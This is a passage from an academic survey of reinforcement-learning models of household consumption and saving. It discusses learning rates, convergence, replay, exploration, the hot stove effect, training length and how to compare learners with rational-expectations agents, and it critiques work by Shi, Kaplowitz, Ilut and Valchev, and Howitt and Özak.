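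where $x_t$ is the latest target and $x_0$ the starting value. The weights fade geometrically. This is the old adaptive-expectations rule, in which people revise a forecast by a fixed share of the latest error.

In the Good and Bad example, an agent values Good at 10 and Bad at 8.18. It starts with the true value of trying Risky once and then playing Safe, which is 10.17. The agent tries Risky and falls to Bad, so its target is $1.5 + 0.9 \times 8.18 = 8.86$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of Risky drops halfway to the target, to 9.52. This raises the implied chance of falling from 0.2 to 0.6.

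The jump follows a simple rule. As long as the values of Good and Bad stay fixed, the value of Risky is a straight-line function of the implied chance $p$, so revising the value is the same as revising $p$:

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,(1 - p)\ \text{ after a fall}, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \eta\,p\ \text{ after a success}$$

An agent that does not represent probabilities therefore behaves as if it had adaptive expectations about them. Since Safe is worth 10, the agent now prefers Safe, and it would do so at any learning rate above about 0.13. An agent that weights all its experience equally would react much less. If it had fallen twice in ten tries, a fall on the eleventh would raise its implied chance of falling to 0.27 and leave Risky worth 10.05, still more than Safe.

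Equal weights make the best use of the data if the world never changes. A constant rate makes sense if the world does change, because old experience then describes conditions that no longer hold. It also suits people who forget. Kaplowitz (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, chooses an intermediate rate, proportional to $1/\sqrt{t+1}$. After fifty quarters this has fallen to about a seventh of its initial level, whereas the $1/t$ rate that produces equal weights would have fallen to a fiftieth. Because the rate depends on the household's age and not on how often it has been unemployed, a first job loss in the fiftieth quarter changes the estimates far less than one in the first quarter.

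Equal weighting has a drawback here that it would not have in a plain average of prices, because the targets contain the agent's own estimates and the early ones are poor. Suppose an agent initially values Good at zero and always plays Safe, which is worth 10. With a rate of $1/t$, its estimate is about 3.7 after 50 periods and only 6.9 after 60,000, because it never discards the targets it computed when its estimate was low. With a constant rate of 0.5, it reaches 9.2 after 50 periods.

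### When the values converge

Tsitsiklis (1994) and Jaakkola and co-authors (1994) proved that Q-learning eventually finds the true optimal values under certain conditions. As Rawat states them, there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each action in each state satisfy

$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \eta_t^2 < \infty$$

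The condition on the first sum lets the values move any distance from a bad start, and the condition on the second makes the effect of luck die out. The proof tracks the error in the values. On average, each target's error is at most $\beta$ times the largest current error, for the same reason that repeated passes through the Bellman equation converge. The rest of the target is noise that averages zero, and the shrinking rates remove it.

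A rate of $1/t$ meets both conditions. A constant rate fails the second, so the estimate never settles. With a constant rate of 0.5, if the agent kept trying Risky, its implied chance of falling would keep fluctuating around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.09 for a rate of 0.1. Kaplowitz's rate narrowly fails the second condition too, as Kaplowitz points out, although in long simulations the household's behaviour seemed to return towards the rational solution.

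The theorem also relies on strong assumptions about the environment. The transition probabilities must stay fixed, so a lasting rise in the risk of job loss breaks the guarantee. The state must contain everything that helps predict the next one. Every situation must also keep recurring, but people are young only once and most lose a job only a few times. Moll adds that the values are guaranteed to converge only in the limit and that learning may be slow in practice. Sargent had similar reservations about adaptive algorithms as accounts of behaviour in real time, but liked them as a way of choosing between equilibria. The theorem shows that the learning rule has no built-in bias, but not that a household modelled over fifty quarters will be nearly right by the end.

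### Replaying the past

So far the agent has used each experience once and then forgotten it. The order of events therefore affects the values it learns. Suppose circumstances force the agent to take Risky five times, and it falls twice. It initially values Risky at 10.17 and has a learning rate of 0.5. If the two falls come first, it ends up valuing Risky at 10.34, which is above Safe, but if they come last, it ends up at 9.26, well below Safe.

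Now let the agent store the five experiences and replay them. It draws one at random, applies the Q-learning rule, puts it back and draws again, with a learning rate that shrinks as the theorem requires. Each draw of Risky ends in a fall with probability two fifths. The agent is in effect living in a second world, whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in its record:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ in } s \text{ led to } s'}{\text{number of times the agent took } a \text{ in } s}$$

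The convergence theorem applies to that world as well as the real one. If the record covers every action in every state, the values converge, like those of a fully trained critic, to the solution of the Bellman equation with $\hat P$ in place of $P$. With Good and Bad valued as before, the value of Risky converges to 9.85 regardless of the order of the falls.

A model-based learner reaches the same values by counting how often each action led to each state, then planning with those frequencies by dynamic programming. Model-free and model-based learning therefore agree once the model-free agent has replayed a fixed record for long enough, but they differ when it replays little. In the worst-case results that Rawat collects, ordinary Q-learning that uses each experience once needs roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ times as much data as model-based learning. That is ten times as much when $\beta$ is 0.9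 and a hundred times as much when it is 0.99.

In an intermediate design called Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990, the agent learns a model and uses it to generate imagined experiences, which it treats like real ones. The amount of replay or imagination per period measures how much the person thinks between choices. An agent that does none acts from habit, while one that does a great deal is close to Sargent's econometrician, who re-estimates everything from the full record.

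### Shi's actor and critic

The share of its goods that Shi's agent consumes can be any number between 0 and 1, so Q-learning would have to search this whole range for the best share at every update. Shi avoids the search by training a second network, the actor, to choose a share that the critic values highly. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent observes its goods $s_t$ and consumes the share that the actor gives, plus some random noise for exploration.
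2. It receives the logarithm of its consumption as a reward, and what it saved produces next period's goods. With 10 units and a share of 0.6, the reward is $\log 6 = 1.79$. In Shi's baseline calibration the 4 units saved typically produce about 35 units.
3. It stores the goods, the share, the reward and the next period's goods in its memory.
4. Once the memory holds enough experiences, it draws a random batch of them.
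5. For each experience $i$ in the batch it computes the target $y_i = r_i + \beta Q(s_{i+1}, \mu(s_{i+1}))$, where $\mu$ is the current actor without the noise.
6. It adjusts the critic to reduce the average squared gap between $y_i$ and $Q(s_i,a_i)$.
7. It adjusts the actor so that the critic gives a higher value to the actor's choices in the remembered states.

The critic's adjustment is the original rule in another form. If $\theta$ stands for the critic's parameters, a step that reduces the squared gap is

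$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\,y - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

where $\nabla_\theta Q$ records how much the value would change if each parameter rose a little. When every value is a separate entry in a table, each entry is its own parameter, the last factor is 1, and the rule is the one at the start of this section. In a network, $\eta$ no longer measures how far a value moves. Shi's rates of 0.001 for the critic and 0.0001 for the actor are therefore not comparable with the 0.5 in the example.

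Shi's learner can also make mistakes because its actor adjusts more slowly than its critic. The critic may already assign a higher value to consuming a lower share while the actor still consumes the old one, so the learner doesn't choose the share it values most. Kaplowitz's household avoids this problem by fitting a polynomial to its network's values and picking the exact optimum given its current estimates, so all its mistakes come from the values.

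### How networks spread errors

A household's savings almost never return to exactly the same amount, so a table with one entry per amount would rarely use an entry twice. A neural network solves this by using experience at one level of savings to adjust the values of other levels too, but this also spreads errors between levels.

Suppose a household estimates the value of holding savings $x$, measured in years of income, as a straight line, $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x$. At savings of 2, it receives a target 2 units below its estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule lowers $\theta_0$ by 0.2 and $\theta_1$ by 0.4. The estimate falls by 1.0 at savings of 2 and by 1.8 at savings of 4, even though the household has never had savings of 4. An extra unit of savings now looks less valuable at every level, so the household saves less.

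If savings are instead measured from a typical level of 3, the household is at $-1$. The same surprise still lowers $\theta_0$ by 0.2, but it now *raises* the slope by 0.2, and the household saves more. This change of scale would leave a regression's forecasts the same, but here it reverses the prediction. Networks are far more flexible than a straight line, but they learn by the same kind of step, so technical choices such as the scaling of inputs can act as hidden assumptions about behaviour. Anyone who attributes a pattern of spending to past experience should check that the pattern remains when those choices change. This applies especially to Kaplowitz, who explains household behaviour by errors in the network's values that evolve with experience.

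The convergence theorem also does not cover networks, because it assumes that values are stored in a table. In 1995 Leemon Baird constructed a problem with six states in which Q-learning's estimates grow without limit, even though the approximation is linear. This happens because the learner combines approximation with targets built from its own estimates and data from behaviour other than the policy being valued. Shi's learner has all three features. The deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games in 2015 remained stable partly because its targets came from a frozen copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 steps. Such techniques are fine in a solver, but they have no obvious counterpart in a person.

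### What a replay memory assumes about people

The deep Q-network also used replay to stabilise learning, with a memory of a million experiences. Replay was meant to break up the similarity between consecutive experiences, and the argument for it did not rely on human memory. Shi calls the replay store the agent's memory but offers no evidence that people use their past this way.

Taken literally, uniform replay is a strong assumption. The agent remembers exactly what it had, what it did, how satisfied it was and what followed, and it is as likely to recall an event from long ago as one from last month. This tends to give all experiences equal weight. That fits poorly with Ulrike Malmendier and Leslie Sheng Shen's work on unemployment and household spending, which Kaplowitz uses as a target, because their index of past unemployment gives recent experience more weight.

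A modeller can make the memory more human by shortening it or by drawing recent events more often. A store of the last twenty quarters gives equal weight to everything in those five years and excludes anything earlier. Kaplowitz's household has no store, so an experience persists only through its effect on the network. That assumption is easier to defend than a twenty-quarter store in a model of habits, but it means the household cannot reconsider an event whose meaning has changed.

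### Ilut and Valchev's reasoning agent

People also work things out by reasoning, without waiting for experience. *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024) combines reasoning and learning from experience in one model. The agent knows its tastes and the true transition probabilities, but not the optimal action values, because they are hard to compute.

The agent holds a best guess $\hat Q(s,a)$ for every action value, a variance that measures how unsure it is of each guess, and a covariance for every pair of values. It treats any group of values as jointly normal, so its belief is a Gaussian process. The covariances reflect how similar the agent thinks two situations are. If it thinks that being unemployed with savings of 2 is much like being unemployed with savings of 2.1, it learns about both from experience of either.

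Each period begins with a free lesson. The agent compares the reward $r$ that it has just received for taking $a$ in $s$ with what its guesses implied, and revises its guess for every state $x$ and action $b$:

$$\hat Q(x,b) \leftarrow \hat Q(x,b) + \eta(x,b)\,\big[\,r + \beta \hat Q(s',a') - \hat Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $a'$ is the action that looked best in the new state. The bracket is the familiar surprise. What is new is that the learning rate follows from the agent's own uncertainty:

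$$\eta(x,b) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\text{signal},\,Q(x,b)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{signal})}, \qquad \text{signal} = Q(s,a) - \beta Q(s',a')$$

The modeller no longer sets a learning rate directly. An experience changes a value a lot if the agent is uncertain about that value and the option it belongs to is similar to the one just tried. The modeller specifies explicitly how far each experience should generalise, whereas in a neural network this depends on the architecture.

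When outcomes depend on luck, the formula wrongly treats the state that happened to follow as the average outcome. Suppose the agent is sure of the values of Good and Bad and unsure only about Risky. The learning rate for Risky is then 1, so a single fall moves its value to 8.86 and leaves the agent certain of it. Adding noise to the signal would fix this. Ilut and Valchev mention this extension as a way to relax an approximation. If luck has variance $\omega$ and the agent's initial uncertainty about Risky has variance $v$, the rate for the $t$-th try becomes $1/(t + \omega/v)$. This is equal weighting, with the starting value counting as $\omega/v$ experiences. When the two variances are equal, the first rate is 0.5, as in the example.

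After this free lesson the agent can reason. Reasoning gives it noisy signals about the true action values in its current state, and it chooses how precise they are. The cost is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of uncertainty before to uncertainty after, multiplied by a parameter $\kappa$, so halving a variance costs the same whether it was large or small. The agent gains because it dislikes being unsure, with a weight $w$, and because uncertainty forces it to experiment. It chooses actions with probabilities

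$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\hat Q(s,a)/\delta\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\hat Q(s,b)/\delta\big)}$$

where a larger $\delta$ means more random choices, and $\delta$ rises with the uncertainty that remains. The best plan is to reason until uncertainty falls to a threshold proportional to $\kappa/(w + \delta h)$, where $h$ governs how much experimentation uncertainty calls for. If uncertainty is already below the threshold, the agent doesn't think at all.

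This plausibly describes a household that acts out of habit in familiar circumstances and works out its budget when it first loses a job. Two households with the same income and savings may behave differently because only one has lost a job before. If $\kappa$ is zero, the agent reaches the fully rational solution by reasoning.

The model is theoretical so far. Ilut and Valchev expect it to help explain why past income shocks affect later spending, but they describe such applications as work in progress. The model also assumes that the signals centre on the true values, so reasoning is right on average. That makes sense for someone who knows the probabilities but struggles with the calculation. A household that does not know its risk of losing its job cannot discover it by thinking harder, so its signals should centre on the values implied by its own beliefs. To simulate the signals, a modeller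 must also first compute the rational solution, which is the task Moll hoped to avoid.

### Where the values start

Shi starts the networks at random, to match the aim of learning "from zero". Consumption is erratic at first and becomes steadier with training. A random start suits the study of how an agent could learn at all, but an adult who opens a first bank account has already watched other people earn, spend and run out of money.

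Kaplowitz's households start at the rational solution, so any later departure from rational behaviour must come from experience and the learning rule, not from an arbitrary start. This assumption is awkward because a household that cannot solve a Bellman equation starts with the solution, and its first lessons can only move its values away from the correct ones. Similarly, one unlucky try made the estimate worse for the agent that had correctly valued Risky at 10.17. The rational start could represent advice handed down by earlier generations, but that doesn't explain why the household abandons good advice so readily.

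A third possibility is to ask people how likely they think they are to lose their jobs, solve the Bellman equation with their answers, and use the solution as the household's initial values. The household would then start with errors that people actually make, instead of random errors or none.

The choice of starting value matters most for rare events. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a separate value for each situation, the starting value keeps 73 per cent of its weight after three experiences of that situation and less than 1 per cent after fifty. A household that has been unemployed for only three quarterly periods would therefore still act mostly on the modeller's assumption about what unemployment is like.

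### Does a model-free learner understand anything?

Moll worries that modelling people as having no structural understanding of the world may be too simple. But a "model-free" agent is less limited than the name suggests. It does not store transition probabilities, but Rawat notes that its action values still encode the long-run consequences of actions, and an agent that replays its recorded experience can reach the same values as one that counts transitions and plans.

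The modeller also builds in a good deal of knowledge. Kaplowitz's household knows its own tastes, its budget and the interest rate, and it knows that only its savings and employment matter for the future. Kaplowitz concedes that the model doesn't explain how the household knows this last fact. The household has to learn only the later value of its savings, which people plausibly can't calculate.

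The objection is stronger when information arrives in words. A worker who reads that the factory will close in six months can start saving that evening. A purely model-free learner cannot use the news this way, because only its own rewards and the states it visits can change its values. Adding the announcement to the state does not help if the learner has never experienced one. To capture the worker's response, the modeller has to give the agent at least a partial model, in which closure means no wages, and let it plan with that model. Learned values can then cover what the worker has no model of, such as how hard it will be to live on savings. Nicholas Barberis and Lawrence Jin similarly model investors who combine a model-free value with one calculated from their beliefs about returns.

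## Setting exploration and the length of training

How irrational a learner looks depends largely on two settings outside the learning rule: how often it tries actions that do not look best, and how long it has been learning when the modeller records its behaviour. These settings determine what the modelled person has had a chance to find out.

In the Good and Bad example, the agent that fell in two of its five tries of Risky estimates the chance of falling at 0.4, when the true chance is 0.2. Without exploration, it always takes the action that looks best, which is Safe. It therefore learns nothing more about Risky and loses 11.5 per cent of the attainable value however long it trains.

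### Self-confirming beliefs and the hot stove effect

A belief, true or false, is self-confirming if acting on it never produces data that contradict it. The agent is right about Safe and wrong about Risky, but it only tests the first belief. If it instead underestimated the risk, believing the chance of falling was 0.1 when it was really 0.5, it would play Risky, fall repeatedly and raise its estimate.

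This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, hot or cold. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) offered the effect as an alternative to explaining caution by character or culture. Learners who repeat what has worked correct their overestimates, because they keep choosing the overrated options, but their underestimates persist because they avoid the underrated ones. The effect is strongest for risky options, whose variable results are more likely to produce a bad early impression.

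The effect can be large. Suppose an agent knows that Safe is worth 10, tries Risky first, weights all its tries equally and always takes the action that looks better. It gives up Risky once its estimated chance of falling passes 0.306. A fall in any of the first three tries is enough, and this happens to 49 per cent of agents. About six in ten eventually give up Risky, although it is the better action. An observer would call these agents risk-averse, although their preferences are risk-neutral.

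A constant learning rate makes this worse. At a rate of 0.5, the agent always abandons Risky after its first fall, which happens on the fifth try on average. At a rate of 0.1, four falls in a row are always enough to make it abandon Risky, so even an agent that starts with the correct belief is certain to do so eventually.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell) extends the argument to learners who still sample an option they think is inferior, but less often, because they too are slower to correct that belief when it is wrong.

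For a household, the effect depends on whether what it does affects what it learns. It learns about the risk of job loss whatever it does, but if it never saves, it won't learn what unemployment is like with half a year's income in the bank.

### Ways of exploring

The simplest remedy is to choose at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the agent stuck on Safe tries Risky in 5 per cent of periods. With average luck, five more tries bring one more fall, making three falls in ten tries. The estimated chance of a fall is then 0.30, just low enough for the agent to prefer Risky again. This takes about 100 periods, which is too long for anyone to benefit if a period is a year. Once the agent has learned, it loses only about 0.4 per cent of the attainable value through random choices, compared with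 11.5 per cent if it had stayed stuck on Safe.

Ilut and Valchev's agent uses softmax choice, which makes it more likely to choose actions it values more highly. With the randomness parameter $\delta$ at 0.1 and Risky valued at 9.85 against 10 for Safe, the agent tries Risky about 18 per cent of the time. But an agent that has concluded from a single fall that Risky always fails values it at 8.86 and tries it about once in 86,000 periods. Softmax therefore corrects large underestimates far more slowly than small ones, which it corrects quickly.

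The effect of $\delta$ also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change a rational agent's choices, but a softmax agent with the same $\delta$ would almost stop exploring. A modeller who takes $\delta$ from one study has to rescale it for a different utility function.

When the action is a continuous quantity, such as the share of cash to spend, the usual way to explore is to add noise to the chosen amount. Shi uses noise that is correlated from one period to the next, so a spell of overspending lasts several periods. Shi thinks people probably explore this way, but offers no evidence.

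Directed exploration favours actions that the agent knows little about. It might add a bonus of $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ to the value of an action the agent has tried $n$ times. After five tries the bonus is 0.18, which raises the value of Risky from 9.85 to 10.02 and makes the agent try it at once. If the agent then falls, its estimate rises to 0.5 and Risky is worth only 9.85 even with the bonus, so the agent abandons Risky again. Standard versions avoid this by making the bonus grow slowly over time, so that the agent never abandons an action permanently.

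Softmax and directed exploration have the best support as descriptions of how people explore. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2006) had people choose among four slot machines whose payoffs drifted. Softmax fitted their choices better than random choice with a fixed probability, and the researchers found no sign that people gave uncertain options a bonus. Robert Wilson and colleagues (2014) varied how many choices people had left. When people had six left instead of one, they more often picked the option they knew less about, and they also chose more randomly. This suggests that people use both directed and random exploration, and explore more when they have time to use what they learn.

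These were laboratory games in which each choice took seconds and brought an immediate reward. They are weak evidence of whether a family would experiment with its savings for a year to learn from the experience. A modeller who adds noise to household spending is making an assumption, and should show how the results change with the amount of noise.

### Shi's three savers

Shi's *Learning from zero* is the most direct test of what exploration does to a saver. In its growth economy, output is $y_t = z_t k_t^{\alpha}$ and productivity follows

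$$\ln z_t = \mu + \rho \ln z_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is random and $\rho$ measures how long good and bad luck last. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.99$, the optimal saving share $\alpha\beta$ comes to 39.6 per cent of output, whatever $\mu$ and $\rho$ are.

The baseline learner's noise starts at a scale of 1 and falls to a floor of 0.3, which is still large for an action between 0 and 1. Shi compares three agents with low, middle and high exploration that are otherwise alike and equally trained.

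In the first experiment, $\rho$ is zero and $\mu$ is 0.1, except for one period when $\mu$ jumps to 3. All three agents consume more and return to their earlier level within a few periods. The middle and high agents respond promptly, while the low agent responds late and more weakly. The middle agent has the highest utility. The high agent does better than the low one during the shock, but not before or after it, because it invests so much that it has little left to consume.

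In the second experiment, $\rho$ rises permanently from 0 to 0.7, and all three agents permanently change their consumption. The middle agent again has the highest utility. Shi concludes that the agents adapt and that their behaviour fits Milton Friedman's permanent income hypothesis, under which lasting changes in income affect consumption more than temporary ones.

The conclusion is too generous, because an agent that had learned nothing could produce both patterns. Suppose an agent always saves some fixed share $x$, however foolish. Its output follows

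$$\ln y_{t+1} = \ln z_{t+1} + \alpha \ln x + \alpha \ln y_t$$

The share affects only the level. In the first experiment, any such agent's consumption jumps to about 18 times its usual level, then drops to 3.2, 1.6 and 1.2 times that level. In the second, raising $\rho$ while leaving $\mu$ at 0.1 also raises the average of $\ln z$ from 0.1 to 0.33, so any such agent ends up consuming about 48 per cent more. This can explain every response except the low agent's delay. Shi presents the delay as a useful result of varying exploration, but it may just reflect how the network responds when output is 18 times its normal level.

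The levels say more about what the agents learned. Before the permanent change, output settles at around 0.18 for the low agent, 0.6 for the middle one and 1.0 for the high one. The equation above gives the fixed share that would produce each level. The cost of saving a share $x$ for ever follows from the average of

$$\ln(1-x) + \frac{\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha\beta}\,\ln x$$

where the first term is the effect of eating less now and the second is the effect of having more output later. Its maximum is at $x = \alpha\beta$.

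| Agent | Output reported by Shi | Implied share saved | Equivalent permanent cut in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low exploration | 0.18 | 6% | 55% |
| Middle exploration | 0.6 | 36% | 0.4% |
| High exploration | 1.0 | 78% | 43% |
| Exact solution | 0.64 (calculated) | 39.6% | none |

The last two columns are approximate, especially for the high agent, which would be saving 90 per cent if its output were 1.1 instead of 1.0. But they match Shi's description, in which the low agent consumes almost everything and the high agent invests nearly everything. Both agents behave this way throughout the second experiment, not only after productivity changes.

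Shi also measures the average squared distance between each learned policy and the exact one. This distance shrinks with training, fastest for the agent with the middle level of exploration, whose final policy is very close to exact. In Shi's results, the agent with the highest level learned more slowly than the middle one, although Rawat summarises the paper as showing that more exploration speeds up learning.

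### Bounded rationality or failed training?

Shi describes the low agent as too cautious and the high agent as too adventurous, as if these were temperaments. This is hard to accept because the mistakes are so large. A household that could double its living standards by saving more would probably notice, or see that its neighbours had.

The baseline learner starts with large random choices and keeps every experience in memory. If the low agent began the same way, its memory contains plenty of evidence about saving. In that case, a self-confirming belief, where an agent never saves and so never learns what saving brings, cannot explain its behaviour. Mistaken beliefs about productivity cannot explain it either, because in this economy they do not affect the best share to save.

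Shi doesn't settle on a cause, but suggests that the high-exploration agent may build up resources to sustain its experiments. That doesn't fit the algorithm, because the critic's targets leave out future exploration noise, so the values the agent learns don't include any benefit from saving for later experiments.

A more ordinary explanation is that training failed. Rawat notes that Atashbar and Shi, using the same family of algorithm, had unstable runs when the discount factor was high and the critic's settings were poor. A discount factor of 0.99 is high. Runs can also differ widely. In Rawat's comparison with dynamic programming, returns were about 45, and the standard error over ten runs implies a standard deviation between runs of about 4.7.

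Shi reports no repeated runs for any of the three agents. With only one run at each level, we cannot separate the effect of exploration from that of the random starting networks. Until someone repeats the runs, failed training is the better guess for the cause of the near-corner saving, though exploration may well be the cause.

To test this, a modeller can train each agent ten or more times from different random starts and see whether the low agents always consume nearly everything. They can also check whether the critic assigns a higher value to the actor's chosen share than to the alternatives. If it does, the agent is acting on a false valuation, which could model a mistaken person. If it doesn't, the actor's policy does not yet match the agent's own values.

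Even a robust result would be hard to apply to another problem. According to an earlier version of the paper, the level of exploration is relative to the environment, so a high level in one problem could be low in another, and Shi recommends trying many levels. A noise scale of 0.3 is therefore not a fixed household trait that applies across different decisions.

### One lifetime or thousands

Shi's baseline agent learns over 150 episodes of 5,000 steps each. If a step is a quarter, which suits a discount factor of 0.99, the training lasts 187,500 years. Shi says that other settings would shorten this, but the most serious objection to using such an algorithm as a model of a person is that it learns from far more experience than a person has.

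The objection predates deep learning. Friedman suggested in 1953 that people could find roughly optimal behaviour by trial and error. Allen and Carroll (2001), in *Individual Learning About Consumption*, tested this for a consumer with an uncertain income who cannot borrow. They simplified the task by having the consumer choose only a target for cash in hand and the share of any excess over it to spend. The best rule of this form is almost as good as the exact solution.

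The consumer judges a rule by living with it and adding up the discounted satisfaction. Since luck affects the total, it has to try each rule many times. To find a good rule more than 80 per cent of the time, it had to try each of 400 rules 200 times, for 50 years each time, which adds up to 4 million years. A cleverer search that needed to compare only four rules would still take about 10,000 years. The problem itself makes learning slow, because spending a little more today lowers wealth for many years, and random income hides the effect.

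Howitt and Özak (2009), in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, got the time down dramatically by changing what the consumer pays attention to. Their consumer compares two adjacent periods. Under the best plan, an extra unit spent today should be worth as much as the same unit saved and spent tomorrow, so after each period the consumer computes

$$e_t = \beta R\,u'(c_{t+1}) - u'(c_t)$$

where $u'$ is the satisfaction from a little more spending and $R$ is one plus the interest rate. Suppose satisfaction is logarithmic, $\beta$ is 0.95 and savings earn nothing. A consumer who spends 1 this year and 0.8 next year finds $e_t = 0.95/0.8 - 1 = 0.19$. The positive error means that, with hindsight, it spent too much, so it adjusts its rule. (The full method leaves borrowing limits out of the planned spending for $t$.)

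Within 500 periods, these consumers lost less than 0.5 per cent of the rational consumer's equivalent consumption, with a probability above 0.9. Their average loss fell to around 1 per cent in fewer than 25 periods. For comparison, Howitt and Özak cite an experiment by Brown, Chua and Camerer in which people needed about 120 periods to learn to save well.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could learn to save from experience, but it assumes the consumer knows many things that a learner that sees only its rewards does not. The consumer knows its satisfaction function and that function's derivatives, the interest rate, and the lowest and highest possible income, and it understands why comparing adjacent periods is the right test.

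The same simulations also contain a trap much like the hot stove. When income risk is moderate, a consumer who spends everything each period loses less than one who follows a randomly chosen rule does on average. A consumer who tries a random alternative will therefore usually be disappointed and go back to spending everything, even though the best simple rule would cut the losses to between a third and a twentieth of their size. If there is a small chance of almost no income, however, spending everything leads to very large losses.

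Modellers of reinforcement learners have three other replies to the problem of time.

The first is to start the agent near the rational solution, as Kaplowitz does. A short life is then enough to study how experience leads a household to behave less well, but any good behaviour may come from the starting point rather than from learning.

A second reply relies on episodic memory. The agent stores individual episodes and judges a new situation by the most similar ones, rather than adjusting its values slightly after each event. One spell of unemployment can then guide its behaviour in the next. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues made this case in 2019, but they also argued that such fast learning depends on slower learning, because the agent must already know which situations are alike. In a model of adults, the modeller has to supply that knowledge or explain where it came from. Replaying memories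 also can't give the agent experience of events that never happened to it.

The third reply is that people learn from each other. A million households that share their experience gain as much in one year as one household would in a million years. When Howitt and Özak let consumers copy part of their neighbours' revised rules, the time to get within 0.5 per cent fell to about 100 periods in some cases. But Yıldızoğlu, Sénégas and colleagues (2014), in *Learning the optimal buffer-stock consumption rule of Carroll*, found that neither individual adaptive learning nor imitation led to satisfactory saving. Their agents did better when they formed expectations from a mental model that evolved with experience.

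The difference is probably in how well the people being copied are learning. Howitt and Özak's neighbours are already revising their rules in a sensible direction, so imitation spreads the improvement, but it helps less when everyone is learning badly. Either way, this reply gives up the idea that a household's values come only from its own past, which made the approach attractive for explaining why people with different histories behave differently.

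### When to read off behaviour

A learner's behaviour changes as it trains, so a modeller's conclusion can depend on when training stops. In Howitt and Özak's main simulations, the chance of being within 0.5 per cent of the rational consumer was typically around a third or a half after 50 periods, and above 90 per cent after 500. The same model could therefore be used to report that learning leaves many people irrational or that it makes nearly everyone rational. If a period is a year, 500 periods is longer than a human lifetime, so only the earlier result could describe real people.

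Some learners never settle, such as those that give constant weight to new experience. Howitt and Özak's consumers who learned this way had a lower chance of being that close to the rational consumer, sometimes dramatically lower, however long the simulation ran. For learners that never settle, the modeller should report an average over many periods, because the choice of any single date is arbitrary.

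The results of a simulation also depend on whether learning and exploration noise were on. With the networks frozen and the noise off, a simulation shows the habits that the agent has formed. Turning the noise on adds random mistakes, some of which an observer could take for a response to a shock. The agent can adapt to anything new only if learning is still on. Shi says that the agents adapt in real time, but a frozen agent with a fixed saving share would also have consumed more after the permanent change. Running the experiment once with learning on and once with it off would show how much of the response came from learning.

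A modeller should therefore state how many periods the agent had been learning for, how long each period is, how much the agent was exploring, whether its values were still changing, and how many separate runs the results cover. For a household model, results are usually most informative when taken at a point within a lifetime, even if they look worse there.

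## Comparing the learner with a rational-expectations agent

A modeller can measure how far a learner falls short of full rationality by comparing it with a rational-expectations agent in the same environment. Both agents have the same tastes and income and face the same random shocks, but the rational agent also knows the transition probabilities and can solve the Bellman equation. If the two behave differently, the learner may lack knowledge or experience that the rational agent has, which is what the modeller wants to study, or the algorithm may have failed to use the experience the learner did have. The comparison alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

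### Three measures of the gap

The household in the earlier example earns 100 this year and will earn 40 next year if it loses its job. The true risk of job loss is 10 per cent, but the household believes it is 2 per cent, so it saves 1.4 when it should save 6.1.

The simplest measure is the distance between the two policies, which is 4.7 here. In a larger problem, the modeller averages the gap, usually squared, over many states and must choose how much weight to give each one. If states are weighted by how often the household visits them, the average describes its ordinary behaviour. Equal weights also capture mistakes it would make in states it rarely visits.

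Lost welfare expresses the gap as the share of consumption that the rational household could give up each year and be no better off than the mistaken one. If $U^*$ and $U$ are their average total satisfaction over the two years, computed with the true risk, the share $x$ solves

$$2\log(1-x) = U - U^*$$

The household saves less than a quarter of what it should but loses only 0.13 per cent, because close to the best choice the benefit of saving one more unit nearly equals its cost.

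Chen and colleagues measure how far the household deviates from the Euler equation, the condition that links consumption today and tomorrow:

$$d = \left|\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{c_{t+1}}{c_t}\right)^{-\sigma}\frac{R_t}{\pi_{t+1}}\right] - 1\,\right|$$

Here $c$ is consumption, $\sigma$ sets how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises, $R$ is one plus the interest rate and $\pi$ is one plus inflation. A rational household scores zero. The measure is convenient because the modeller can compute it without solving the rational model.

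The example has no interest, inflation or discounting, and $\sigma$ is 1, so $d$ is the gap between 1 and the average of $c_t/c_{t+1}$. For the mistaken household, $d$ is 0.11 when the average uses the true risk and zero when it uses the household's own belief of 2 per cent. The zero shows that the household plans correctly given its belief, so computing $d$ both ways separates a false belief from bad planning.

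Chen and colleagues replace the average with the outcome that occurred. This is harmless in their case because they switched off random shocks when they used the measure, but it fails when there is risk. The rational household spends 93.9 this year and either 106.1 or 46.1 next year, so in hindsight it has always saved too much or too little. Its average score would be 0.21, while the mistaken household would score 0.16 and look more rational. A modeller should average the errors over the true probabilities before taking the absolute value.

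All this assumes that the learner cannot affect its surroundings. When many learners interact, each group creates its own environment, so comparing the groups' welfare can mislead. Rawat instead measures exploitability, which is the most that one agent could gain by switching to its best policy while all the others keep theirs. In one of Rawat's simulations, agents try to stay close to a moving crowd. Learners that remembered where the crowd had been had an exploitability of about 60, compared with 87 for learners without a memory, so they were closer to equilibrium. But their average return was lower, at −1,187 compared with −1,021.

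### A shortfall nobody intended

Numerical error can easily be mistaken for bounded rationality. In Rawat's business-cycle test, dynamic programming returned 45.86, while two learning algorithms, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), returned 45.17 and 45.82 respectively. Neither learner was meant to represent a less rational household, but the results would have been the same if it had been.

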